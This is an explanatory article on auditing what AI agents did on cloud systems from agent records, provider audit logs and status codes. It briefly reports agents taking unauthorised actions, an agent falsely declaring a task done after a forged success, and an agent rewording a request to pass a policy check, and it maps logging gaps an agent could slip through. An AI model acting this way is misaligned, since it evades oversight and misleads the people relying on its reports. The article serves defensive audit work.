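# Auditing what AI agents did on cloud systems from API logs and status codes

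## How an agent acts on a cloud system and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, with some freedom to choose its own steps. Many companies now let agents work on cloud systems, using computing resources rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. An agent acts on these systems mostly through requests sent over a network, such as requests to create a machine, list disks or read a file. The software that runs the agent can log the requests as it sends them, and the provider can log them as they arrive. An auditor uses these logs to work out what the agent did, compare that with what it reported, and determine whether it broke its rules and, if so, who is responsible.

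Administrators have long read cloud logs to find out which colleague deleted a server. An agent adds a series of steps that no person chose individually, followed by the model's own written summary of them. Both have quickly become common. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, describe a sharp rise in agent releases in 2025, along with increasing autonomy, and say these trends continued into 2026. They warn that agents now carry out sequences of actions so long that they are difficult to reconstruct afterwards, and cite early evidence of agents taking unauthorised actions on behalf of people who were not their owners.

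### From an instruction to an effect

Suppose a developer types, "Start a new virtual machine in our test project." A virtual machine is a computer that runs as software on the provider's hardware, and a project is a group of a customer's resources.

The instruction goes first to the harness, the software that runs the agent, which passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and the format of their inputs and outputs, and the model decides when and how to call them. This step can leave the first record. The harness usually writes the instruction into the agent record, its log of the run, and if the developer sent the instruction through a chat or ticket system, that system may also hold a copy.

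The model may itself run as a cloud service. The harness then reaches it through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and the provider can log the exchange. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, customers can log calls to the models on Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, and activity on several AWS products for running agents, but they have to switch this logging on.

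A model returns text. To act, it includes a tool call in that text, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic; the developer's code runs the tool, or for some tools Anthropic's servers do. When the tool runs on Anthropic's servers, the model's provider has first-hand knowledge of what ran, and the harness has only the information the provider returns. Each tool call has a unique identifier, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains is used later to match the call with its result. The harness normally writes the tool call and its identifier into the agent record. The cloud provider doesn't receive that identifier unless someone has built the harness to send it.

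Before carrying out the tool call, the harness may compare the command with a list of permitted ones or ask the developer to confirm it, and a well-designed harness records the answer. Some deployments also route calls through a gateway, a component outside the agent that can record a call or refuse it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Aegis, which sits between the model's decision and its execution. Aegis allows a tool call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and in each case stores the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision. In the paper's test, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, which is small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. Nian, Yuan and colleagues built Aegis themselves, and nobody outside the group has yet confirmed the figure.

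For the virtual machine, the harness would probably run the provider's command-line program, which turns the command into an API call. Tool calls and API calls do not correspond one to one. A tool call that reads a file on the harness's own machine causes no API call. One that runs a script looping over a list of machines can cause hundreds, and the agent record will then show a single entry, with the text of the script, for all of them.

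An API call contains an action, a target, parameters and a credential. The credential ties the call to a principal, which is the account, role or service identity that makes the call. The agent may have its own principal, or it may use the developer's account, in which case its calls look the same to the provider as ones the developer typed by hand.

The provider checks the credential to identify the calling principal, and checks whether that principal has permission for the requested operation. More than one component handles the call. In Azure, a central service called Azure Resource Manager authenticates the request, then sends it to the resource provider, which completes the operation, according to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*. If the principal lacks permission, the service refuses the request and no machine starts.

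The cloud provider can write its own record, the audit log. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says these logs are meant to help customers answer "who did what, where, and when?", and each entry has a field for the caller's identity. Google Cloud also keeps a separate log of cases where a service denies access because of a security policy violation.

If the check succeeds, the service starts the machine. A call can also have effects after it ends. For example, an agent can make one request to set up a group of machines that grows automatically to meet demand, and machines may be added and removed for weeks as a result. Google Cloud records these later changes in another log, which covers changes its own systems make without direct user action.

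Finally, the service returns a response that includes a status code, which briefly reports the call's outcome. The code may be an HTTP number (200 for success, 403 for a refusal), a named error such as AccessDenied, or a code such as PERMISSION_DENIED from gRPC, another protocol for calls between programs. The command-line program receives the response, may shorten or reword it, and passes it to the harness. The harness puts what it received into a tool result with the matching identifier, adds that result to the agent record, and sends it to the model. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the process, or writes a closing message to the developer.

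### Two records, two writers

A run on a cloud system can leave two main records, the agent record and the cloud audit log, which overlap only partly. On AWS, the cloud audit log is CloudTrail, which captures an agent's API calls, while a separate product, AgentCore Observability, captures the agent's chains of reasoning. The developer's instruction, the rules that came with it, the model's text and any command that never left the harness's machine normally appear only in the agent record. Only the cloud audit log contains the provider's own entry showing which principal a call arrived under and what its outcome was.

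Who writes each log matters as much as what it contains. The harness writes the agent's log and is itself part of the system being audited, so the log is less reliable if the harness has a fault or the agent can write to the log files. The cloud provider records the same actions independently of the harness. An auditor who finds the same deletion in both logs therefore has much better evidence than one who finds it in only one.

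Several organisations have to do their part before both records are available in usable form. Bengio and colleagues propose that an agent's developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting and protect the logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, possibly across organisations, the operator of the layer that coordinates them has to keep the trails coherent. Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory because practice in this field is young, so this division of tasks is best read as a sensible proposal.

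### Managing resources and using what is in them

Starting a virtual machine is an operation on the control plane, the part of a cloud system that customers use to create, configure and delete resources. They use what a resource offers or contains through the data plane. In Microsoft's examples, a customer creates a storage account or a database through the control plane, then reads and writes data in the storage account or queries the database through the data plane. AWS calls the log entries for the control plane "management events" and those for the data plane "data events".

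Both the control plane and the data plane include reads and writes. For example, listing the machines in a project is a control-plane read, and overwriting a stored file is a data-plane write. Closely related operations can fall on different planes. Deleting a disk is a control-plane operation, while reading the blocks of a disk's snapshot (a saved copy of the disk) through the AWS interface for that purpose counts as a data event.

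Protections on one plane don't necessarily apply to the other. Microsoft warns that a lock against deleting a database does not stop users from deleting its data through queries. An agent could therefore still empty a locked database.

The distinction matters to an auditor because the providers log the two planes differently. AWS's *Logging management events* states that its logs include management events by default, both reads and writes, but leave out data events, which cost extra. Google Cloud logs every call that changes a resource's configuration, and customers cannot turn this off. It records reads of configuration together with operations on the contents, in a separate log that is off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data warehouse. So an agent that only looks at the settings of its machines will ordinarily leave entries on AWS and none on Google Cloud. The data plane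 also includes more than web requests, because a person or an agent can log in to a virtual machine or a database server and work from inside.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even extensive auditing can fail if the system wasn't built to provide that evidence.

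In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for a human operator. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. They argue that a defensible verdict has five parts, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c its context, ν the finding (complied or violated), r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record. Each part needs its own kind of evidence. The context can reverse the finding. If the agent had first tried a different email, run into a policy check and then tried again with new wording, the log of the sent email would not show whether the new wording was a legitimate correction or a way round the check.

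It may be equally hard to tell from the logs who was responsible. Nian and colleagues describe a chain in which a user instructs an agent, the agent invokes a skill (a packaged set of abilities, often from a third party), the skill uses a tool, and the tool calls a service. The service's log may identify only the last caller.

Companies already have observability tools, which trace an agent's steps and display them on a dashboard. Engineers build these tools to find faults, and they may be enough for that purpose. Nian and colleagues argue that such a display can include every prompt and tool name and still lack the approvals, the callers' identities and any protection against alteration. They agree that blocking harmful actions is important, but point out that actions the system allowed still need a trace, as do human decisions to override a block.

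Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They define accountability as something an auditor establishes from the evidence, so the need for adequate evidence follows more or less from the definition. How far real systems fall short is still an open question, and their evidence on it is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which they treat as a sign that the more demanding conditions for an audit are probably missing too. They examined no commercial deployments and have not yet completed an audit of a live system.

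Researchers also differ somewhat on how much an audit has to recover. Bengio and colleagues want an agent's decisions as well as its actions to remain reconstructible. Nian and colleagues limit themselves to actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and task handoffs between agents. The narrower aim suits cloud work better, at least as a starting point, because an auditor can use the provider's log to help reconstruct actions but has only the agent record for the agent's reasons.

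### The disk example

The following case is constructed; it describes no real company or run, and it will recur throughout. An agent receives the instruction to delete unused disks in a test project. It works under one rule: it may delete a disk only if the disk carries the tag "test" and a person has approved the deletion. (A tag is a label that customers attach to a resource.)

Deleting a disk changes a resource on the control plane, so the provider should log each deletion by default. It is harder to check whether a deletion followed the rule, which depends on the disk's tag and a person's approval. The tag can't be looked up once the disk is gone, so an auditor needs an earlier record of it. The person may have given approval in a ticket, in a chat or aloud, and the cloud provider may have no record of it.

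## What a log entry contains and what its status code proves

Suppose the agent in the disk example works on AWS and deletes one disk. AWS calls its virtual disks volumes, and the API call that removes one is DeleteVolume. A shortened, invented entry for it in CloudTrail might look like this:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T10:32:07Z",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/disk-cleaner/run-42"
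  },
  "eventSource": "ec2.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteVolume",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "192.0.2.10",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.13.5 ... command/ec2.delete-volume",
  "requestParameters": { "volumeId": "vol-EXAMPLE1" },
  "responseElements": { "requestId": "5f0c-EXAMPLE" },
  "requestID": "5f0c-EXAMPLE",
  "eventID": "b71e-EXAMPLE",
  "readOnly": false
}
```

### A deletion in CloudTrail

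The `eventTime` field gives the time the service completed the request, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. The time comes from the clock of the AWS machine that handled the call, so the agent can't alter it by changing its own clock. The model wrote its tool call slightly before this time, and the disk may take some minutes after it to disappear. AWS delivers entries in files, and its *CloudTrail log file examples* notes that a file can contain records from any time before its delivery. An auditor should therefore sort the entries by `eventTime` rather than by arrival.

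The `userIdentity` field contains the principal, here a role named disk-cleaner, which several agents or people may share. `eventSource` is the service (EC2, which rents out virtual machines and their disks), `eventName` is the operation, and `awsRegion` is the group of data centres the agent sent the request to. `readOnly` is false because the agent requested a change.

The inputs to the call are in `requestParameters`. For a deletion this is probably the most useful field in the entry, because it shows which disk the agent asked to delete. It doesn't show the disk's tags. Customers can set up an enriched log that includes the tags of the resources in a call, but AWS notes that events about deleted resources will not have them, so the enriched log can't be used to check whether a deleted disk was tagged "test". CloudTrail also omits the parameters if they exceed 100 KB. A deletion won't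 come near that limit, but a call that passes a very large configuration could.

`responseElements` contains what the service sent back. AWS leaves it null for calls that only read data. For calls that create, change or delete something, the content depends on the service and the operation. In one of AWS's samples, a user starts two machines, and the response gives each machine's previous state as "stopped" and its current state as "pending". The entry doesn't show whether either machine ever ran. A null response doesn't mean the call failed, since in another sample a user successfully adds a colleague to a group called Admin and the response is null.

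The deletion entry has no `errorCode` field, which in CloudTrail normally means the request succeeded. AWS adds `errorCode` and `errorMessage` only when a request returns an error. Its sample of a failed call is an attempt to change the settings of a log that doesn't exist. The error code is `TrailNotFoundException` and the response is null. The response was also null for the successful change to the Admin group, so an auditor who looked only at the response could not tell the failure from the success. CloudTrail records the error's name, but its list of fields doesn't include an HTTP status code.

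Some AWS services put their errors inside `responseElements` rather than in `errorCode`. One is the AWS MCP Server, which offers AWS operations to agents as tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In a sample entry that AWS publishes for this server, the response gives the outcome of the tool call as `isError: false`. A search for entries with an `errorCode` could therefore miss failed tool calls. A search by tool name can also fail, because CloudTrail drops the prefix that the agent's software shows. For example, `aws___retrieve_skill` is logged as `retrieve_skill`.

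`sourceIPAddress` is the network address from which the request came. `userAgent` describes the program that sent it, and in AWS's samples it includes the version of the command-line program and even the command, such as ec2.stop-instances. This can help an auditor distinguish an agent's script from a person clicking in a web console. But the caller supplies the text, and an agent that can run commands can normally change it. Google Cloud's *AuditLog*, a reference for the fields in its own entries, warns that the equivalent text is not authenticated. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* goes further and warns that it "must not be trusted". (Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across a group of machines, and it keeps its own log of API calls.)

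The service generates `requestID` and returns it to the caller, so a harness that keeps the full response can use it to match its own record to the log entry. CloudTrail generates `eventID` afterwards to label the entry, and the agent doesn't receive it.

### The same outcome in four formats

Google Cloud, Azure and Kubernetes record much the same facts under other names. They differ more in how they express the outcome.

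| Log | Success | Failure | Separate entries for start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | No `errorCode` | A named error, such as UnauthorizedOperation, and a message | No such pair in the list of fields |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | Empty `status` | A gRPC code, stored as a number, and a message | Yes, for operations that take time |
| Azure Activity Log | `status` is "Succeeded" | `status` is "Failed", usually with an HTTP code in `subStatus` | Yes, for writes, deletions and other actions |
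| Kubernetes audit events | An HTTP number and "Success" in `responseStatus` | An HTTP number and a message | Depends on which stages the administrator keeps |

An auditor who searched all four logs for "403" would find refusals in the Kubernetes log and probably in the Azure log. The same search could return nothing from CloudTrail or the Google Cloud log, even if many calls had been refused.

On Google Cloud, a call refused for lack of permission has the status code 7, the gRPC number for PERMISSION_DENIED. The sample entry in Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* records a successful change to a permissions policy, and its `status` is an empty pair of brackets. Two other fields can strengthen the evidence. `authorizationInfo` lists each permission the call needed and whether the caller had it. `resourceOriginalState` contains the target's earlier values, and Google Cloud includes it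 only for operations that successfully modified the target, so its presence is better evidence of a change than the absence of an error. If the service fills in this field for a deletion, it might also preserve a label that the auditor can no longer look up.

Google Cloud writes two log entries for an operation that takes time, one when it starts, marked `first`, and one when it completes, marked `last`. Both entries have the same operation identifier. An operation that finishes or fails immediately has a single entry with both markers. But some services leave the operation field empty when an operation fails, so an auditor who only looks for matching pairs could overlook failures.

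Azure also records the start and outcome of every write, deletion or other action that goes through Azure Resource Manager, according to Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema*. The entries for one operation share an `operationId`. The HTTP code isn't always in `subStatus`, where an auditor would expect it from the schema. In Microsoft's sample of a successful change to a network's security settings, `subStatus` is empty and `statusCode` contains "Created". In another sample, `subStatus` contains "Created (HTTP Status Code: 201)". Microsoft cautions that the schema describes a general structure and that services can depart from it, so an auditor should look at real entries from the service before writing a search.

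Kubernetes audit events have a stage as well as a status. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists four stages, and an auditor will mostly use two of them. The server writes a RequestReceived event when the request arrives, before there is an outcome to record, and a ResponseComplete event once it has sent the whole response. A third stage, Panic, means that the server software crashed while handling the request, and doesn't show whether anything changed.

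The administrator of a Kubernetes cluster decides which stages of each request to log and in how much detail. At the Metadata level, events include the caller, time, target and operation but not the request or response body. Of the four formats, this one is the most explicit about a call's HTTP code, but the log is empty if the administrator supplies no audit policy.

### What each code settles

Google Cloud publishes a list of errors for its AI models that pairs HTTP codes with gRPC names, such as 404 with NOT_FOUND and 429 with RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED, and gives their causes. A request that an organisation's policy disallows can return 400, the same code as a request with a formatting error. An auditor who searches only for 403 can therefore miss attempts to use something forbidden.

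The table applies the common codes to a request to delete one disk.

| Code | What the service reports | Did this call delete the disk? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | It handled the request | Yes, or the deletion has begun | A later check of the disk's state |
| 202 | It accepted the request for later processing | Unknown | A completion entry, or a later check of the disk's state |
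| 400 | The request is invalid or fails a condition | No | The error message, for the reason |
| 401 | It could not authenticate the caller | No | Later entries, in case the agent tried again with another credential |
| 403 | The caller lacks permission | No | Later entries, in case another principal deleted the disk |
| 404 | It cannot find the disk | No, but an earlier call may have | Earlier entries with the same disk identifier |
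| 409 | The request conflicts with the disk's current state | No, but a competing call may have | The entry for the competing operation |
| 429 | A limit on requests or capacity applies | No | Later entries, for a retry |
| 500 or 503 | It failed or is unavailable | Unknown | The disk's state, together with the log entries for the disk |
| None, because the client timed out | Nothing that reached the client | Unknown | The cloud audit log and the disk's state |

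The answers in the third column are based on what the codes are supposed to mean, but a faulty service could make a change and then return an error that implies it hadn't. When the answer is important, the auditor should also check the disk. If the disk is missing, the auditor knows that somebody deleted it, but not whether this call did.

The table also assumes that the call asks for a single change, but one call can cover many resources. AWS's sample request to start machines lists two of them, and the response gives a separate state for each. For calls like this, the auditor has to read the result for each resource, because one code for the whole request can't show them separately.

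The codes 500 and 503 are harder to interpret than the refusals. Google Cloud lists both overload and the failure of a dependency (another system the service relies on) as causes of a 500. An overloaded service may have rejected the request before doing anything, but if a dependency failed halfway through, some of the work may already have taken effect.

### Accepted work that stalls or fails

Many cloud operations continue after the service has answered. AWS warns that after a *DeleteVolume* request, a volume can remain in the "deleting" state for several minutes. It can also get stuck there. AWS explains in a support article that if a customer requests a snapshot immediately before the deletion, the volume waits until the snapshot is complete. An agent that backs up each disk before deleting it would cause this delay. CloudTrail would record both requests as successful, and the agent might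 report that the disk was gone while it still existed.

A snapshot only delays the deletion. Other work can fail outright after the service has accepted it. A machine that AWS reports as "pending" may never start, and the log entry for the request will look the same either way. CloudTrail can add an addendum to an entry later, but the reasons AWS lists are late delivery, a missing or incorrect field, and an outage in the service that sends the events, none of which covers a failure in the work itself. The auditor therefore has to check the machine's later state. On Google Cloud or Azure, the entry for the end of the operation may be enough.

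The HTTP status code 202 means that a server has accepted a request but has not finished processing it. The web article *202 Accepted* notes that the HTTP specification calls the code "intentionally non-committal", and that HTTP has no standard way for the server to tell the caller later whether the request succeeded. A service might send an email when it finishes, or provide an address where the caller can check progress. An agent misreads the code if it treats 202 as completion. If it checks the address and finds the work complete, it has better grounds for its report, and the auditor can use the same evidence if the harness keeps the result of the check.

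### Timeouts and retries

Suppose the harness gives up on the deletion after ten seconds, and the service finishes it after twelve. The agent record will contain a timeout and no status code from the service. CloudTrail will contain an entry without an error, with an `eventTime` two seconds after the harness stopped waiting. The agent could report in good faith that the deletion failed when it had succeeded. It could also mistakenly report that the deletion succeeded if the request never reached the service.

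Google Cloud's list of errors includes a nearly identical example. The client sets a ten-second deadline, which is too short for the request, and the result is a 504, DEADLINE_EXCEEDED. A setting chosen by the harness's developer can therefore produce a code beginning with 5, which by convention means a server-side fault. The same list gives 499 as the code for a request that the client cancels. Neither code shows whether the service had already acted.

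In Kubernetes, an audit event at the RequestReceived stage shows that the request reached the server, even if no later event exists. Administrators often omit events from this stage to save space, and the example policy in the Kubernetes documentation does so for every request. If the server then crashes before it writes any later events, the log has no record of the request, which may still have taken effect.

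A retry after a timeout can make a success look like a failure. Suppose the service deletes a disk, but the response gets lost on the way back. The request times out, and the harness, or the command-line program acting on its own, sends it again. This time the service returns "not found" because the disk is already gone. If the agent record contains only the final result, it shows an error, and the agent may tell the developer that the disk never existed.

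In CloudTrail the sequence is easier to understand if the auditor looks up every entry with that disk's identifier, not just the last one. There will be two DeleteVolume entries with different `requestID` values. The earlier one has no error and records the disk's deletion. A "not found" with no earlier deletion in the log points to another cause, such as a mistyped identifier or the wrong region.

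Repeating a request to delete a disk has the same result as sending it once, but repeating a request to create a machine can produce two machines. Many services let the caller attach a token to a creation request so that the service recognises a repeat. An auditor who finds an unexplained second machine should check whether the harness attached a token. Google Cloud recommends no more than two retries for its AI models, with a delay of at least one second that increases each time.

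### Dry runs

AWS lets a caller test whether it has permission to delete a volume without deleting it. When the caller uses the DryRun option, the service only checks permissions. According to *Volume / Action / delete*, from the documentation of AWS's Python library, the service always responds to this test with an error: DryRunOperation if the caller has permission and UnauthorizedOperation if it doesn't.

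A person or program that counts every error as a failure would misread both answers to a dry run. DryRunOperation means the caller had the permissions it needed, but the deletion could still have failed, because a volume attached to a machine can't be deleted whatever permissions the caller has. A caller without permission gets UnauthorizedOperation whether it makes a dry run or actually tries to delete the disk. Checking permissions before acting is quite different from trying to delete something the agent wasn't allowed to touch, so the auditor should look for signs of a dry run in the logged parameters, the error message and the text of the agent's command.

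### The wrong target

If an agent copies the wrong disk identifier from a list, or works in the wrong region, the service deletes the disk named in the call and returns no error. The log entry has the same form as one for a correct deletion. Its parameters show which disk the agent named, but to find the mistake, the auditor has to compare that identifier with the instruction and with the list of disks the agent was using.

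AWS prevents some of these mistakes by allowing customers to delete a volume only when its state is "available", meaning that it isn't attached to any machine. An agent that tried to delete a running machine's volume would get an error. But a detached volume may still contain needed data, such as the only copy of last year's accounts, and AWS has no way to detect this.

If someone deletes a disk called "scratch" and creates a new one with the same name, two log entries about "scratch" may concern different disks. Google Cloud's format has a field for a unique identifier, `uid`, partly for this reason. An auditor who has only the name should check whether anyone created or deleted a resource with that name between the two entries.

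### A forged success

In all of these cases, the service returned an accurate response or none. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the response is false. Their agents used websites rather than cloud APIs, but the websites reported outcomes with the same HTTP codes.

The researchers built a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers had changed it. They scored each run on the data the website stored at the end and disregarded what the agent claimed. In one group of changes, software between the browser and the server returned an apparently successful response, but the server's data did not change. An agent could discover this by looking at the relevant page again.

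This group made up 504 of the 3,114 altered runs by six agents that read web pages as text. The agents failed 70% of them, from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop, received a forged HTTP 200 and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order. The same agent completed the task on the normal site.

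The 70% figure overstates the effect of the forgery because some of those runs would have failed anyway. Across the whole benchmark, the agents' failure rates on the normal sites ranged from about 28% to 67%. The returned-item example is clearer evidence because the matching run succeeded, and Yin and colleagues found other cases with the same pattern. They tested only consumer websites in English, with a single text-based harness, so the rates may not apply to agents that manage cloud systems. Newer models may also check their work more often.

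For an auditor, the possibility of a false success matters more than its frequency. A tool result containing "200" shows only what reached the harness. A false success could come from a faulty gateway, a test version of a tool that someone forgot to switch off, or a wrapper script that always prints "ok". The auditor can check the result against the provider's independent log. If the agent record shows that a disk deletion succeeded, but CloudTrail has no matching entry or one with an error, the auditor has good reason to doubt the success. Checking whether the disk still exists can then settle the question.

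### Success and permission

A status code shows how a service handled a request. It does not show that the agent achieved its task or that company policy permitted the action. Some cloud services also log the results of their own permission checks, which are separate from company policy. In Google Cloud, a granted permission in `authorizationInfo` means that the principal's settings allowed the operation, but those settings may be much broader than the rules the company gave the agent.

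In the disk example, the role disk-cleaner may have permission to delete any disk in the project. The rule about the tag and the approval exists only in the agent's instructions, so the service can't check a deletion against it. CloudTrail would contain the same entry, with no error code, if the disk had lacked the tag or nobody had approved its deletion.

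## Which actions the logs miss

A search of a cloud audit log can find nothing because the agent did nothing or because the log doesn't cover what the agent did. In the disk example, CloudTrail should have an entry for each deletion but probably none for the request for approval. An auditor needs to know what each log can contain before treating a missing entry as evidence that the agent didn't act.

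Host-level and network records can fill some of the gaps. A host-level record comes from a machine's operating system or a tracing program on it, and lists the programs that ran and sometimes the files they used. A network record lists connections between machines. According to AWS's *Logging and Events*, customers can collect operating-system logs, traffic logs (VPC Flow Logs) and records of domain-name lookups in CloudWatch Logs, the AWS service for storing and searching logs.

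### Six actions and four records

The table applies only if the harness logs every tool call, which a faulty harness may not do, and somebody has set up the host-level and network records.

| Action | Cloud audit log | Agent record | Host-level record | Network record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a resource, such as deleting a disk | Yes, by default | The tool call, though one script can make many changes | The command that sent the request | A connection to the provider |
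| Reading stored data | Often only if the customer turns this on | The tool call and usually the data it returned | The program that read the data | A connection and the amount of data |
| Running a shell command in a virtual machine | No, unless the agent sends it through a provider's service | The command and its output | The command and the programs it started | Only the traffic it causes |
| Calling an outside website | No | The address and the reply, if the agent uses a web tool | The program that made the connection | The address, time and amount of data |
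| Asking another agent | Only if that agent runs on a cloud service with logging turned on | The question and the answer | The programs involved, if both agents run on the machine | A connection, if the other agent runs elsewhere |
| Requesting approval | No, unless the request goes through a provider's service | The request and the decision, if the harness handles them | Usually nothing useful | At most a connection to the chat or ticket system |

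The cloud audit log misses the most inside a virtual machine. If the agent logs in to a machine and empties a folder, that command makes no API call to the provider, so CloudTrail has no entry for it. A command that calls AWS does leave an entry, but it may be recorded under the machine's role instead of the agent's.

The agent record can also miss data that a script handles. Suppose an agent writes a short program that sends a customer list to an outside website. The agent record contains the program's text and whatever it printed, and the network record contains the website's address and roughly how much data was sent. If the program read the list from a file and encrypted the connection, neither record contains the list.

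When one agent asks another for help, the first agent's record contains only its side of the exchange. The second agent's tool calls are in the record of its own harness, which may belong to a different company.

### Agent logs on AWS and Azure

AWS customers may have to search several places for records of a single agent run. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident run records, lists three AWS pipelines for model and agent activity besides CloudTrail. One logs calls to models on Bedrock, another produces reasoning traces for Bedrock Agents, and the third shows the activity of AgentCore agents in CloudWatch.

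*NovaFabric* adds that each large provider's pipelines mainly cover models running on that provider's own service. The paper proposes a new system, so it may overstate the faults of existing ones, but this claim fits AWS's own guidance, in which AWS promises automatic capture of reasoning and tool calls for agents on AgentCore's runtime. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop, uses another company's model and deletes AWS disks would leave entries in CloudTrail and probably none in the other three.

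Microsoft offers a more unified log for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the agent automatically writes nine types of event to one table in the customer's account. They cover:

- replies to the user
- calls to the model
- tool calls
- the start and end of a session
- decisions about which agent should handle a task
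- handoffs between agents
- the progress of an incident
- commands run through Azure's command-line program
- a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action

Each tool call has a start event with its input and an end event with its output, and both contain the same call identifier. A start event without an end event means the tool may have acted without the harness receiving a result. The approval event is also useful because it records the kind of decision that the rule in the disk example depends on. Microsoft lists the fields of several event types but not this one, so an auditor would need to check a real entry to see whether it includes who approved.

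The harness writes these events, even though a Microsoft service stores them. The auditor still needs the Azure Activity Log for the provider's own record of a deleted disk.

### Events that are off by default

CloudTrail records data events, network activity events and Insights events only if the customer turns them on, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. Network activity events are calls sent through a private connection to AWS, and Insights events flag unusual activity. Without data events, the log doesn't show when an agent reads or deletes a file in S3 (AWS's file storage), changes an item in a DynamoDB database, or runs a function on Lambda, a service that runs short programs. An agent could delete every file in a storage bucket without leaving a log entry, although deleting the bucket itself would leave one.

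Turning on data events still doesn't produce a full record. AWS's sample log entry for a message sent through its notification service replaces both the subject and the message with a note that the text is hidden for security reasons. The IoT Greengrass service doesn't log requests it refuses for lack of permission, so an auditor could not count an agent's forbidden attempts there.

From 21 December 2026, AWS will deliver two new types of event to customers who already log S3 data events, according to the edition of its guide for regions in China. One covers failed authentication, and the other covers actions under lifecycle rules, which customers can use to delete files automatically after a set time. Until then, only a separate S3 access log contains this activity. The lifecycle events will help auditors trace delayed effects, because an agent can change a lifecycle rule in one call and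 S3 can then delete files for months without another call from the agent.

AWS also doesn't log calls to AgentCore Gateway, a component through which agents can reach tools, unless the customer sets this up. It warns that a busy gateway can quickly generate thousands of entries. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* adds that CloudTrail redacts the contents of requests and responses. An auditor can therefore establish that a call went through the gateway, but needs the agent record to see what the agent requested and received. For the AWS MCP Server, AWS says it logs all actions with tools that require authentication, but it's unclear what it logs for the other tools.

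On Kubernetes, the administrator chooses one of four audit levels for each kind of request. `None` records nothing, `Metadata` records an entry without the request or response body, `Request` adds the request body, and `RequestResponse` adds both bodies. The request body contains the new settings, so a `Metadata` entry can show that an agent changed a program's configuration but not what it changed. Deletion entries omit much less at this level because the metadata includes the target.

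Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API*, a company blog post from November 2026, describes such a case. The team suspected that an agent had made an unintended configuration change, but the log showed only that a certain account had called the API at a certain time. According to the post, many clusters use something close to the Metadata level to save storage. The post cites no survey to support this, and the company sells a platform for running agents. However, the Metadata level does omit request bodies by design.

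### Late and expired entries

AWS delivers CloudTrail entries in files, so a missing entry may not have arrived yet. An auditor can find the usual delay in an account by comparing the `eventTime` of past entries with the time their files reached the storage bucket. It makes sense to wait well beyond the longest delay found before concluding that a call left no entry.

Log entries also expire. AWS keeps a free history of management events for 90 days, searchable without any setup. If an agent deletes a disk in January and nobody misses the data until May, the entry will be gone from that history. Creating a trail (AWS's term for continuous delivery of entries to a customer's own storage) in May will not recover it, because a trail delivers only events that happen after it is created. Customers who already had a trail in January can keep the files for as long as they like. CloudTrail Lake,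 a paid store for searching entries, can keep them for up to ten years after the event.

The agent record may expire much sooner. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days, compliance logs for one to seven years, and debugging logs for 7 to 14 days. If a team treats the agent's prompts and tool results as debugging data, an auditor who arrives after a month will find the deletion in CloudTrail but no record of why the agent made it.

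### Exports from coding agents

Many agents that work on cloud systems are commercial coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Their harness often runs on a developer's computer, so the company must export the harness's records to get them into a central log. AWS has published a guide to analysing Claude Code usage in CloudWatch through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for exporting logs, measurements and traces. It updated the guide in July 2026, when it launched a CloudWatch feature for coding agents.

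Other providers have adopted the same standard. *NovaFabric* notes that Azure's agent view can accept records from agents built by other companies. Google Cloud recommends building agents with its development kit because the kit's output follows the standard's conventions for AI systems.

A shared format makes records easier to combine but doesn't make them complete. An export designed to track spending may contain token counts, session counts and tool names, which aren't enough to identify a disk that an agent deleted. The auditor should check whether the product's current settings include prompt text, tool call inputs and full tool call outputs, and confirm this with a test run. Even a full export comes from the harness, so it won't contain the actions of a program that the agent started unless that program reported them.

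### Tracing an agent from the operating system

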